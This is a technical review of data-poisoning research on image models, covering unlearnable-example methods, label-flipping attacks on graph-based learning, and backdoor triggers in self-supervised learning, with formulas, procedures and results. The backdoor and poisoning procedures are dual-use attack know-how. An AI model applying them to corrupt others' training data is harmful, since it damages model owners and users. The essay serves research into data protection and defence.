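The next table gives linear-probe accuracy for a ResNet-18 when attacker and trainer use the same contrastive method. The class-wise form does use labels, because the attacker sums the gradients of all the images in a class before each update.

| Dataset and method | Clean | Random noise | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
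| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 65.2% | 59.8% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3% | 61.0% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

In five of the seven rows, the poison made without labels did more damage than the poison made with them. Both exceptions are BYOL rows, and the gap in each is under three points. This is good evidence that an attacker who knows the trainer's contrastive method gains little from knowing the classes.

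The damage is still milder than in supervised training, where label-guided noise of the same size cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 6% and 20%. The strongest attack here left accuracy at 44.9%, more than four times chance. He and colleagues think MoCo and BYOL resist more because the noise has to make two views match through two different encoders. They also found that noise against SimCLR forms more complicated patterns than noise against supervised training, which suggests that contrastive learning is harder to poison.

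To see what the noise was doing, they split the contrastive loss into two parts, one measuring how close together two views of the same picture are and the other measuring how widely the features of all pictures spread out. During training on poisoned CIFAR-10, the first part became far lower for poisoned pictures than for clean ones. After training, the two views of a poisoned picture had almost identical features, while those of a clean picture could be orthogonal, with a cosine distance of 1. The encoder had learned to match views by their noise. The noise patterns against SimCLR also weren't linearly separable by class, unlike most of those that Yu and colleagues examined, so the poison can't have depended on a simple cue to the class.

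Contrastive Poisoning also takes a lot of computing time. He and colleagues needed 8 to 12 hours on four graphics processors to make the noise for a CIFAR dataset, about as long as it takes to train a contrastive model on it. A trainer who suspects the poison also has a fairly good remedy. When He and colleagues randomly dropped a quarter of each picture's pixels and estimated the missing values from the rest, SimCLR's accuracy on sample-wise poison rose from 44.9% to 85.6%. Adversarial training raised it to 79.3%.

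### Unlearnable Clusters

Contrastive Poisoning treats each image as its own group. *Unlearnable Clusters* uses larger groups and mainly targets trainers who use labels other than the owner's.

*Unlearnable Clusters* began by comparing the features, reduced to three dimensions, of networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 and on two label-guided poisons, error-minimising noise and adversarial noise. Both poisons made the features of a class less varied and moved them away from those of clean pictures. The paper calls these effects a loss of "discrepancy" and a loss of "uniformity". They appeared only within the labelled classes, which the paper takes as a sign that the noise had overfitted to those labels. It therefore proposes producing the same two effects in groups that a network finds for itself.

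The attacker first passes all the pictures through a surrogate and takes the features just before its classifying layer. K-means clustering then divides the pictures into *p* groups, ten by default. For each cluster *C*<sub>i</sub>, the attacker trains a new generator, a small network that turns random input into a noise pattern, to minimise this loss:

$$\theta_i=\arg\min_{\theta_i}\sum_{x_{ij}\in C_i} d\Big(f_s\big(x_{ij}+G(\sigma;\theta_i)\big),\; g(\mu_{C_i})\Big)$$

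*x*<sub>ij</sub> is the *j*th picture in the cluster, *f*<sub>s</sub> gives the surrogate's features, and *d* measures distance. The generator *G*, with weights θ<sub>i</sub> and random input σ, outputs the noise. The centre of the cluster is μ<sub>C<sub>i</sub></sub>, and the function *g* replaces it with the centre of a different cluster. In the experiments, *g* picks the next cluster on the list, wrapping from the last to the first. The attacker limits the noise to 16/255 and adds the same pattern to every picture in the cluster.

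The method closely resembles Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted attack, which also paired each class with a wrong one. But it groups the images with k-means, and it aims for a position in feature space instead of a misclassification.

Ten patterns can protect a dataset with more than ten classes, even though pictures from several classes will share a pattern. Suppose a network represents each picture as a single number. One cluster contains a Persian cat at −1 and a Siamese at 1, so its centre is at 0, and the next cluster's centre is at 4. Noise that adds 4 moves the two cats to 3 and 5, and their total distance from the next centre falls from 8 to 2. A trainer who labels the breeds can still separate the poisoned cats with a boundary at 4. But clean cats are at −1 and 1, both below that boundary, so the model classifies both as Persian.

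Real features are far less tidy, but one result in *Unlearnable Clusters* is consistent with this explanation. A ResNet-18 trained on a poisoned set of 37 pet breeds learned its training pictures perfectly but barely improved on clean test pictures. With the noise added to the test pictures, it classified over 60% correctly. A model that relied only on ten noise patterns could predict at most ten breeds, so it would get no more than about 27% right if the breeds are about equally common. The ResNet-18 had therefore probably learned something real about the animals that it could use only when the noise was present.

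The method therefore depends heavily on the quality of the clusters, which in turn depends on the surrogate, so the researchers also tried CLIP. They argue that a good surrogate should recognise as many kinds of thing as possible, because the attacker can't predict what the pictures will show. They also expected CLIP to overfit less to particular classes. An ordinary classifier learns that a picture is a tabby and that every other class is equally wrong, whereas CLIP learns from captions, which can mention the cat, its colour and the sofa. The attacker uses only CLIP's image encoder, so the pictures don't need captions. CLIP usually made the protection stronger, in most cases by a wide margin.

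### Generating noise from concepts and descriptions

Clustering has its own weaknesses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One for All*, object that the clusters are unstable and that the attacker must train a separate generator for each one. Their alternative is a single generator that accepts any picture. It receives the picture *x* and CLIP's features for it, and produces a poisoned version *x*′. Training lowers this loss:

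$$L = d\big(E_I(x'),\,E_T(\hat{x})\big)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{\tilde{x}} d\big(E_I(x'),\,E_T(\tilde{x})\big)$$

CLIP's encoders *E*<sub>I</sub> and *E*<sub>T</sub> map images and text, respectively, into the same feature space. The text x̂ is the concept least similar to the image, and the sum covers the *k* = 5 most similar concepts. The constant λ balances the two parts. For a photograph of a dog, the noise might move the features away from "dog" and "puppy" and towards a phrase that has very low CLIP similarity to the photograph.

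Chen and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet and used it on other datasets without retraining. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 43.68% to 3.10% on pets and from 84.47% to 15.15% on flowers. It worked less well on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small for the generator to process without resizing.

Making poison takes a lot of computation, so an ordinary user who wants to protect her photographs might have to send them to an outside service, which exposes the pictures she wants to keep private. *T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025), short for "text-to-unlearnable example", aims to avoid this by having her send only a description. The service returns noise that she adds to the picture herself.

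The service first has to train a generator, using MSCOCO, a public collection of photographs with captions. CLIP's text encoder turns a caption into features. The generator, which Ma and colleagues adapted from a network for creating pictures from text, combines those features with a random input *z* and produces noise of at most 8/255. Training then adds the noise to the matching photograph and lowers CLIP's own contrastive loss:

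$$\theta_G^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\; L_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}\big(\{f_I(I+\delta)\},\,\{f_T(T)\}\big),\qquad \delta=G(e_T,z;\theta_G)$$

*I* is the photograph, *T* is its caption, *e*<sub>T</sub> is the caption's features, and *f*<sub>I</sub> and *f*<sub>T</sub> are CLIP's two encoders, whose weights stay fixed. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss, falls when each photograph's features are closer to those of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. This is error-minimising noise again, with a caption in place of the class label.

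Ma and colleagues tested this by training CLIP-type models from scratch on protected pictures and captions. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the model trained on clean data placed a correct caption among its first ten results for 49.3% of pictures. T2UE reduced this to 18.2%. Ordinary error-minimising noise reduced it further, to 5.5%, but required access to the pictures. T2UE was also faster, taking 0.3 hours on the smaller Flickr8k dataset, compared with 1.1 hours for error-minimising noise.

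T2UE's results on classification look stronger. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.34% to 10.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.98% to 1.08% on CIFAR-100 when each class had one pattern. But the attacker makes these patterns by filling in a text template, and the paper's example is a prompt for a photo of a cat. The prompt therefore presumably includes the class name, which would make the attack label-guided even though it doesn't need the images.

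Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the protection may weaken if that description is ambiguous. They report that T2UE remained effective when they generated varied descriptions of the same pictures, but the evidence is thin. On Flickr8k, the share of pictures with a correct caption in the first ten results was 5.4% without protection and 5.6% with it. On Flickr30k, the share fell from 8.1% to 3.0%, but the unprotected model already performed poorly.

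Other generators from 2025 also rely on labels during training. Li et al. (2025), in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, aligned noise directly with class labels so that it would carry over to unfamiliar data. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, wanted pictures to resist many kinds of computer-vision task, including those the generator was not trained on. They repeatedly split the available tasks into two halves, try a training step on one half, and correct it using the result on the other. Training lowers each task's own loss, which for classification is the usual loss with labels. After training, the generator's user needs to supply only a picture.

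### Where human labels come back in

*Unlearnable Clusters* describes its method as working without label information. The method doesn't use labels for the pictures being poisoned, but its default surrogate learned its features by fitting ImageNet's labels, and k-means groups the pictures by those features. One of the six test datasets consists of the first 100 classes of ImageNet, so the surrogate had already been trained on the correct classes for those pictures, which are finer distinctions than ten clusters can express. Even so, the protection on that dataset was among the weakest against a ResNet-18.

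An attacker who switches to CLIP as the surrogate replaces class labels with captions, many of which name the objects in the picture in words that trainers are likely to choose as classes. Chen and colleagues rely on captions a second time, because their loss also compares each picture with text concepts. *MUGEN* (2026), a paper on protecting graph data, notes that the methods of Chen et al. and Li et al. both depend on descriptions of concepts or classes during optimisation.

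| Method | What the attacker supplies for the protected pictures | Human annotation used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning, sample-wise | Pictures | None |
| Contrastive Poisoning, class-wise | Pictures and class labels | None |
| *Unlearnable Clusters*, default | Pictures | ImageNet labels |
| *Unlearnable Clusters* with CLIP | Pictures | CLIP's captions |
| Chen and colleagues | Pictures | CLIP's captions and text concepts |
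| T2UE | Descriptions | CLIP's and MSCOCO's captions |
| Qu and colleagues | Pictures | Labels for the training tasks |

Of these methods, only the sample-wise form of Contrastive Poisoning uses no human annotation to make the noise. The attacker trains the encoder on the pictures alone, and labels are needed only to measure the damage. However, the pictures in the experiments weren't a random sample of the web. People had sorted CIFAR-10's pictures into classes of equal size, so the dataset still reflects human labelling even when the attacker ignores the labels.

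For many attackers the distinction hardly matters. A photographer can download CLIP without labelling anything, because other people have already supplied the captions. It matters more when the pictures are unlike anything in ImageNet or on the web. He et al. mention hospitals that share pathology slides and X-rays, and weather services that share satellite images. A general-purpose surrogate might group such pictures by brightness or by the make of the scanner, and its clusters might then bear little relation to a specialist's classes. The loss in *Unlearnable Clusters* doesn't require a surrogate trained on labels, so an owner could instead take features from a contrastive model trained on the same slides. The paper's main experiments don't test this, as they use only ImageNet and CLIP surrogates.

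The fully label-free attack also depends more on guessing the trainer's method. With noise computed using SimCLR, a BYOL model still reached 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the noise was sample-wise, which needs no labels, and 67.2% when it was class-wise, which needs them. Class-wise noise computed using BYOL kept accuracy at about 60% for all three contrastive methods. He and colleagues list as a limitation that the version that transfers best requires labels.

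## The case for combining labels with unsupervised signals

Poison made with labels tends to fail against contrastive learning, and poison made without them tends to fail against supervised learning. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds on CIFAR-10. Error-minimising noise, which is made with labels, ruined a supervised model but lowered SimCLR's accuracy by less than half a point. Contrastive Poisoning, which is made without labels, did roughly the reverse. A company that scrapes protected pictures can therefore try supervised learning first and switch to contrastive learning if the model turns out badly.

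Supporters of a combined attack conclude that an owner who has labels should use them together with a contrastive signal. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, express the aim as a formula:

$$\min_\delta\; \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(f_\delta),\ \mathrm{Acc}(h_\delta\circ g_\delta)\big)$$

Acc is accuracy on clean data, *f*<sub>δ</sub> is the supervised model trained on data with noise δ, *g*<sub>δ</sub> is the contrastive feature extractor, and *h*<sub>δ</sub> is the linear probe on top of it. The attacker's score is the accuracy of the better model, because the trainer would keep that one. A poison that leaves the two models at 10% and 90% scores 90%, while one that leaves them at 45% and 50% scores 50%. Averaging each pair of accuracies would give 50% and 47.5%, which would hide most of the difference between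 the poisons.

### Transferable Unlearnable Examples

Ren and colleagues' method, TUE, starts from Contrastive Poisoning and adds a term, the Classwise Separability Discriminant (CSD), that makes the noise easy to sort by class. Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise already had that property, but they generated it with a fixed procedure, which an attacker can't easily build into another optimisation. CSD measures the property with a number that gradient steps can lower.

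For each class *k*, the attacker averages the noise patterns to find their centre *c*<sub>k</sub>. The spread σ<sub>k</sub> is the average distance from the patterns in the class to that centre, and *d*<sub>i,j</sub> is the distance between the centres of classes *i* and *j*. With *M* classes, the CSD is the average of this ratio over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}$$

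A low value means that each class has compact noise, far from the noise of the other classes. Suppose a picture has only two colour values, there are two classes, and each class has two noise patterns:

| Noise | Cat patterns | Dog patterns | Spread of each class | Distance between centres | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | (6, 1), (6, −1) | (−6, 1), (−6, −1) | 1 | 12 | 2/12 ≈ 0.17 |
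| Overlapping | (7, 0), (−5, 0) | (−7, 0), (5, 0) | 6 | 2 | 12/2 = 6 |
| Stretched | (1, 6), (1, −6) | (−1, 6), (−1, −6) | 6 | 2 | 12/2 = 6 |

In the first row, each cat pattern lies 1 away from the cat centre at (6, 0). In the second, the patterns alternate along a line (dog, cat, dog, cat), so no single boundary can separate the classes. The third row has the same CSD as the second, yet a linear model can separate its classes perfectly, because the first value is positive for every cat and negative for every dog. The CSD is therefore lower for compact clusters, which linear separability doesn't require. An attacker who lowers the CSD will normally get separable noise, but a high CSD doesn't prove that the classes overlap.

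The full problem combines the CSD with the contrastive loss *L*<sub>CL</sub>, using a constant λ to balance them:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(f_\theta(T_1(x_i+\delta_i)),\,f_\theta(T_2(x_i+\delta_i))\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S\big(\{\delta_i,y_i\}\big)$$

*T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the random alterations that produce the two views. As in Contrastive Poisoning, the attacker alternates between training the encoder *f*<sub>θ</sub> and adjusting the noise. The attacker uses the labels *y*<sub>i</sub> only when adjusting the noise, and only to compute the CSD.

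Because the CSD doesn't depend on the picture, the part of the noise that misleads a supervised model should also work on other pictures. Ren and colleagues tested this by swapping noise patterns among CIFAR-10 pictures of the same class. The swap weakened error-minimising noise, raising supervised accuracy from 15.88% to 30.74%, but barely affected TUE. Noise made for CIFAR-10 also protected the house-number pictures in SVHN. For a dataset with more classes, the attacker can blend the patterns of two existing classes to make extra ones.

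The two terms favour different kinds of noise. A supervised model is easiest to mislead when all cat pictures have the same pattern, but SimCLR is also trained to distinguish one cat picture from another, so the noise that lowers its loss most should differ from picture to picture. Ren and colleagues found both kinds of structure in TUE's noise, which had a texture common to the class and finer detail that varied between pictures. Researchers disagree about whether one faint pattern can meet both requirements well.

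Another weakness is that a trainer may be able to exploit the separability. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets* (2023) warns against relying on it and describes a projection method that let a model learn from some published datasets of this kind.

### Transferable Poisoning

In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) argue that TUE combines two kinds of noise that interfere with each other. They compared the noise from several attacks by frequency. Low-frequency noise changes slowly across a picture, like a tint that fades from left to right, while high-frequency noise changes from one pixel to the next. Error-minimising noise was mostly low-frequency, Contrastive Poisoning was high-frequency, and TUE contained both. Class-targeted adversarial noise, which might give a cat the features of a frog, was also high-frequency, so they combined it with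 Contrastive Poisoning.

Their attack, Transferable Poisoning (TP), uses two networks with the same architecture. The attacker trains the first with labels on clean pictures and then freezes it. The second learns by contrastive learning while the attack runs. Each round has three stages, and each stage goes through the whole dataset:

1. The attacker adjusts the noise so that the frozen classifier moves towards a wrong class, which is simply the next class on the list.
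2. The attacker trains the contrastive network on the noisy pictures.
3. The attacker adjusts the same noise again, this time to lower the contrastive loss of the second network.

Poisoning CIFAR-10 takes 250 rounds. In each, every picture gets one step in the first stage and five in the third, and no step moves a colour value by more than a twentieth of the 8/255 budget. Liu and colleagues gave the contrastive side more steps because they had found contrastive learning harder to poison. Going from one contrastive step to five strengthened the attack on SimSiam, a contrastive method without labels, cutting its accuracy from 41.99% to 17.14%. But it weakened the attack on supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which pictures to pull together, and accuracy there rose from 19.19% to 30.85%.

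Computing the two poisons separately and adding them is simpler than alternating between the attacks, but it was much less effective against FixMatch, a semi-supervised method. If the adversarial noise raises a colour value by 8 and the contrastive noise lowers it by 8, the changes cancel out, and if both raise it by 8, half of the total exceeds the limit and must be removed. Liu and colleagues tried adding two full-strength poisons and cutting the result back to the limit, and also adding two half-strength ones. FixMatch still reached over 94% accuracy in both cases, compared with 32.60% under the alternating attack. Alternation presumably works better because each step starts from noise that already contains the other attack's changes.

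The choice of noise also mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced the adversarial noise with error-minimising noise, a supervised model's accuracy rose from 8.98% to 51.44%. That fits their view that low-frequency and high-frequency noise combine badly. But frequency can't explain why a poison works on its own, since Contrastive Poisoning is high-frequency and barely affected their supervised model.

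Like Zhu and colleagues, they dispute that adversarial noise is linearly separable. But their evidence is weaker than Yu and colleagues' direct test, because it consists of t-SNE plots, which reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can make separable groups look mixed.

### Labels with contrastive augmentations

Wang and colleagues leave the contrastive loss out of the attack altogether. They start from the two main label-guided attacks and change only the random alterations, or augmentations, that the attacker applies to the pictures while computing the noise. Supervised training usually flips pictures and shifts them slightly. Contrastive learning also crops and enlarges parts of them, changes their brightness and colours, and turns some of them grey. If π is a random alteration of this stronger kind, the first attack, augmented unlearnable examples (AUE), solves:

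$$\min_\delta\;\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\; L\big(f(\pi(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

This is error-minimising noise with π added. For CIFAR-10, the attacker runs 60 rounds. Each round, the attacker trains the surrogate *f* for one pass and takes five noise steps per picture, drawing a new random alteration for every step.

The second attack, augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP), makes the same change to adversarial noise. Its class-targeted version is:

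$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\; L\big(f^*(\pi(x+\delta)),\,y+K\big)\quad\text{where}\quad f^*=\arg\min_f\,\mathbb{E}\; L\big(f(\pi(x)),\,y\big)$$

The procedure is the same as Fowl and colleagues', except that the attacker applies the stronger alterations both when training *f*\* and when computing the noise. Wang and colleagues set *K*, the number of places down the class list, to 1, and also made an untargeted version.

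A single setting controls the strength of the alterations. As Wang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.6 for AUE, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell at every stage, from 83.5% to 52.4%. Supervised accuracy rose slightly, so the attacker trades a little strength against supervised training for much more against SimCLR. Too strong a setting made the poison less effective on CIFAR-10.

Most of the gain for AUE came from converting images to greyscale. Greyscale alone brought SimCLR's accuracy down to 58.7%, whereas colour changes alone left it at 79.4% and cropping alone at 88.7%. Converting to greyscale removes noise that changes a pixel's colour but not its brightness, such as noise that raises red and lowers green by the right amounts. An attacker who includes greyscale images in the optimisation therefore has to find patterns that survive the conversion. AUE's noise was more high-frequency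 than ordinary error-minimising noise, and Wang and colleagues suggest that greyscale removes low-frequency patterns. For AAP, cropping helped most and greyscale made little difference.

### Why the supervised loss can stand in for the contrastive one

Wang and colleagues offer a broader explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels and the stronger alterations, and measured the supervised and contrastive losses at several points during training. The two losses fell together, although only the supervised loss was being optimised. If that holds in general, noise that lowers the supervised loss under these alterations should also partly lower the contrastive loss, which Contrastive Poisoning lowers directly.

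The two losses have something in common, because a network that classifies two crops of one cat as "cat" will usually give them similar features and give a truck different ones. But the labels give the network no reason to tell two cats apart. Suppose a perfect classifier gives every cat the same features and gives trucks features at right angles to them. With τ set to 1 and only one other picture for comparison, a cat's contrastive loss is log(1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.31, when the other picture is a truck, and log 2, or about 0.69, when it is another cat. The loss would also be log 2 if the network couldn't tell any pictures apart.

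Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem for a toy case. It gives an upper limit on the contrastive loss that falls as the supervised loss falls, and it holds with high probability once the supervised loss is small. The assumptions are narrow:

- The supervised loss is the mean squared error, not the cross-entropy loss that the attacks use.
- The network has exactly as many features as classes, and its last layer loses no information. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.
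- The contrastive loss compares each picture with only one other. Wang and colleagues ran SimCLR with batches of 512 pictures, which gives each view 1,022 views of other pictures to be told apart from.

The paper calls the limit "naturally loose" and says that the second assumption is necessary. The limit also requires a very good fit. With ten classes and a last layer that passes the features on unchanged, the formula makes sense only when the supervised loss is below 0.0025. For comparison, a model that gives every class a score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.09.

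The preprint's formula is also wrong, because the last step of the proof replaces a ratio of exponentials, *e*<sup>a</sup>/*e*<sup>b</sup>, with the plain ratio *a*/*b*. For the perfect classifier above, with ten classes, the formula puts the contrastive loss below 0.07, but the loss for a cat compared with a truck is 0.31. A corrected limit would be higher but would still fall with the supervised loss, so the idea still holds in the toy case. The experiment in which stronger alterations steadily lowered SimCLR's accuracy is better evidence, although the result for grey pictures suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from noise that survives the trainer's alterations.

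### Computing cost

Wang and colleagues' main practical argument is speed. They timed five attacks on CIFAR-sized data, using one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor:

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning, with SimCLR | Contrastive loss | 48 |
| TP | Contrastive loss and class-targeted adversarial loss | 16 |
| TUE, with MoCo | Contrastive loss and CSD | 8.5 |
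| AUE | Supervised loss with contrastive augmentations | 2.7 |
| AAP | Adversarial loss with contrastive augmentations | 2.2 |

AUE was about 18 times as fast as Contrastive Poisoning, 6 times as fast as TP and 3 times as fast as TUE, though one sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Contrastive Poisoning and TP. The 48 hours are consistent with the estimate by He and colleagues, who used four processors.

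Contrastive learning is slow because it needs large batches and long training. But Wang and colleagues ran the older attacks with their default settings, so the times in the table also depend on how long each attack runs by default. TP includes a form of Contrastive Poisoning but took a third of the time, probably because it runs for fewer than half as many rounds. Adding labels to a contrastive attack therefore doesn't have to make it slower.

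Speed matters most to an owner whose collection keeps growing. AAP suits such an owner because, like ordinary adversarial poisoning, it can treat each picture as it arrives. Both augmented attacks also remained practical for larger pictures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, AUE took about 12 hours and AAP about 10 on one Nvidia A800. An owner who worries only about supervised training can save far more time by using Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise instead.

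AUE and AAP, which take less compute, damage the model differently from Contrastive Poisoning and TUE. Wang and colleagues normally trained the linear probe on poisoned pictures, assuming the trainer has no others. When they used clean pictures instead, AUE and AAP lost some of their effect, while Contrastive Poisoning and TUE kept nearly all of theirs. Wang and colleagues conclude that optimising the contrastive loss damages the feature extractor itself, whereas label-guided noise leaves useful features in place for a probe trained on clean data.

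## Whether true labels are needed or only groups of similar examples

An attacker who uses TUE, AUE or most other label-guided methods must know the class of every picture. Class labels sort pictures into groups and name each group. If the poison depends only on the grouping, the attacker could use an algorithm to group similar pictures without labelling any of them.

### Swapping noise between pictures

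Besides swapping noise patterns within classes, Ren and colleagues swapped them between classes, so that each picture received a pattern made for a picture of another class. The pictures, their labels and the collection of patterns stayed the same. The table shows a supervised model's accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Dataset and noise | Original | Swapped within classes | Swapped between classes |
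|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error-minimising | 15.88% | 30.74% | 30.15% |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 14.07% | 13.59% | 13.15% |
| CIFAR-10, TUE with SimCLR | 10.67% | 10.16% | 10.90% |
| CIFAR-100, error-minimising | 6.59% | 21.63% | 35.50% |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic | 2.13% | 2.44% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-100, TUE with SimCLR | 0.76% | 1.11% | 1.13% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 33.91%, not 30.15%, for what appears to be the same between-class swap of error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10.

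Whether the last column shows that poison works even when it has nothing to do with the labels depends on how Ren and colleagues swapped the noise. Their formula requires only that each picture receive noise from a picture of another class. They could have exchanged whole classes, giving all the cats truck noise and all the trucks frog noise, or scattered the patterns, so that one cat received truck noise, the next frog noise and the next ship noise.

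After a whole-class exchange, the noise would still identify the class perfectly, because a model could learn that truck noise means "cat". After scattering, a model that detected truck noise could only rule out the label "truck", leaving one chance in nine of guessing correctly. Ruling out one of ten classes gives log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 ≈ 0.15 bits of information, compared with log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for identifying the class exactly.

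Accuracy under synthetic noise stayed at about 13%, which fits a whole-class exchange much better than scattered noise. With scattered noise, the model would have had to learn from the pictures themselves and should have done well on clean test data, as Huang and colleagues' model did when every picture had its own random noise. The names of the groups therefore don't seem to matter, and an attacker who sorted cats from dogs correctly but swapped the two words would make equally good poison. But Ren and colleagues used the true labels to sort the pictures, so their test can't show what happens when the groups match the classes only roughly.

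Error-minimising noise was less effective after every swap, so part of its effect must depend on how well it matches the individual picture. On CIFAR-100, it weakened more when it came from another class, which suggests that matching the class also matters.

Moving noise to another dataset has a similar effect. Ren and colleagues took error-minimising noise made for CIFAR-10 and added it to pictures of house numbers, so a pattern computed for frogs might be added to every seven. The supervised model reached 27.59% accuracy, compared with 11.64% when they computed the noise on the house numbers. For synthetic noise, the two figures were 9.58% and 8.46%. Here too, somebody had to know which pictures were sevens to give them all the same kind of noise.

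### Estimated labels on a graph

If an attacker lacks the true labels, a model's guesses may be good enough. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, tested this on label propagation, an older method for trainers who have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The method treats every example as a point in a network and measures how similar each pair is:

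$$S_{ij}=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2)$$

It then fixes the known labels and chooses the remaining predictions ŷ to make similar points agree:

$$\min_{\hat y}\;\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}(\hat y_i-\hat y_j)^2$$

The constant γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With one unlabelled point, the solution is the average of its neighbours' labels, weighted by similarity. Suppose the point has a similarity of 0.9 to a neighbour labelled +1 and 0.1 to a neighbour labelled −1. Its prediction is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the method classifies it as positive. An attacker who flips the first neighbour's label changes the prediction to −1.

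Liu and colleagues' attacker flips a few of the known labels to cause as many wrong predictions as possible on the unlabelled points. To choose the flips, the attacker would ideally compare the new predictions with the true labels of those points. An attacker without the true labels can run label propagation on the clean data and use its predictions instead.

Using estimated labels instead of true ones made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues tested two classification tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and sorting a collection of texts. The attacker chose the same labels to flip either way, except in one case on the texts, where the attacker could flip only one label. On two regression tasks, where the labels are numbers, estimates made the attack only slightly weaker.

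The regression attack shows how little the labels can matter. Let *K* be the matrix that turns the known labels into predictions for the other points, and let δ be the attacker's change to the known labels. With estimated labels, the attacker solves:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le d}\;\lVert K\delta\rVert^2$$

The formula contains no labels, known or estimated. *K* depends only on how similar the points are, so the attacker can compute the most damaging change from the shape of the network.

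Estimates worked well partly because label propagation was already accurate. In one test it classified 98.46% of the digits correctly before the attack, and flipping three labels reduced that to 50%. Poor estimates could backfire, since flipping the neighbour's label in the example above would correct the prediction if the unlabelled point were really negative. The attacker must also be able to change the trainer's existing labels, which most people who publish pictures can't do.

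### A trigger on one known class

A backdoor attacker usually alters only a small part of the data, so success depends heavily on which pictures receive the trigger. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, started with an attacker who knows the labels. They picked one class from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and pasted a small coloured square at a random position on half of its training pictures, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the dataset. The trainer used no labels for the main training, then fitted a linear probe on a small set of clean, labelled pictures.

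Saha and colleagues pasted the square on every test picture and counted how many of the 4,950 pictures from other classes the probe assigned to the target class (false positives). The averages below are over ten pairs of classes and triggers, for a probe trained on 1% of the labelled data.

| Training method | False positives, clean model | False positives, backdoored model | Share of the 4,950 |
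|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |

MSF extends BYOL by also pulling a picture's representation towards those of its nearest neighbours. In two older methods, the model rearranges pieces of a picture (Jigsaw) or works out how far it has been rotated (RotNet). The averages cover large differences between classes. With BYOL, the attack produced 289 false positives for "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 for "gas mask".

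Saha and colleagues suggest that the square works because it looks nearly the same in both altered views of a picture, so a model trained to match the views can do so easily by detecting it. Since the square appears only on one category, such as Rottweilers, the model learns it as a feature of that category. When they let the square appear in only one of the two views, MoCo v2's false positives fell from 461 to 52, which supports this explanation. Jigsaw and RotNet don't match views, which may explain why the attack hardly affected them, although both were also much less accurate on clean pictures.

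They also put the square on a random 5% of all pictures, without regard to class. MoCo v2's accuracy on test pictures with the square was 41.70%, compared with 46.63% for a clean model. Putting the square on half of one class, or 0.5% of all pictures, had lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, from 47.0% to 42.5%. The paper describes the damage from random placement as much smaller than that from the targeted attack. This is true when the attacker poisoned every picture in the class, which lowered accuracy to 31.8%, but not when the attacker poisoned only half of them. Even so, random placement needed about ten times as many pictures as the 0.5% attack to do similar damage.

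The poisoned pictures don't have to come from a single class. In a test on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Saha and colleagues put the square on a tenth of the pictures in each of ten classes of cat, from Siamese cats to jaguars. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cats with 1,538. In a separate test they poisoned only Rottweilers, and four other breeds of dog were among the five classes with the most false positives. In both tests the model had linked the square to a broad kind of animal, which suggests that a group of similar pictures could be enough for the attack.

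### Finding a group without labels

The group that introduced the no-label backdoor, a different team from the one behind AUE and AAP, tried to find such pictures in unlabelled data. Wang and colleagues judge a set of *M* poisoned pictures by its class consistency rate, the share that belongs to the most common class in the set:

$$\mathrm{CCR}=\max_c\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[y_i=c]$$

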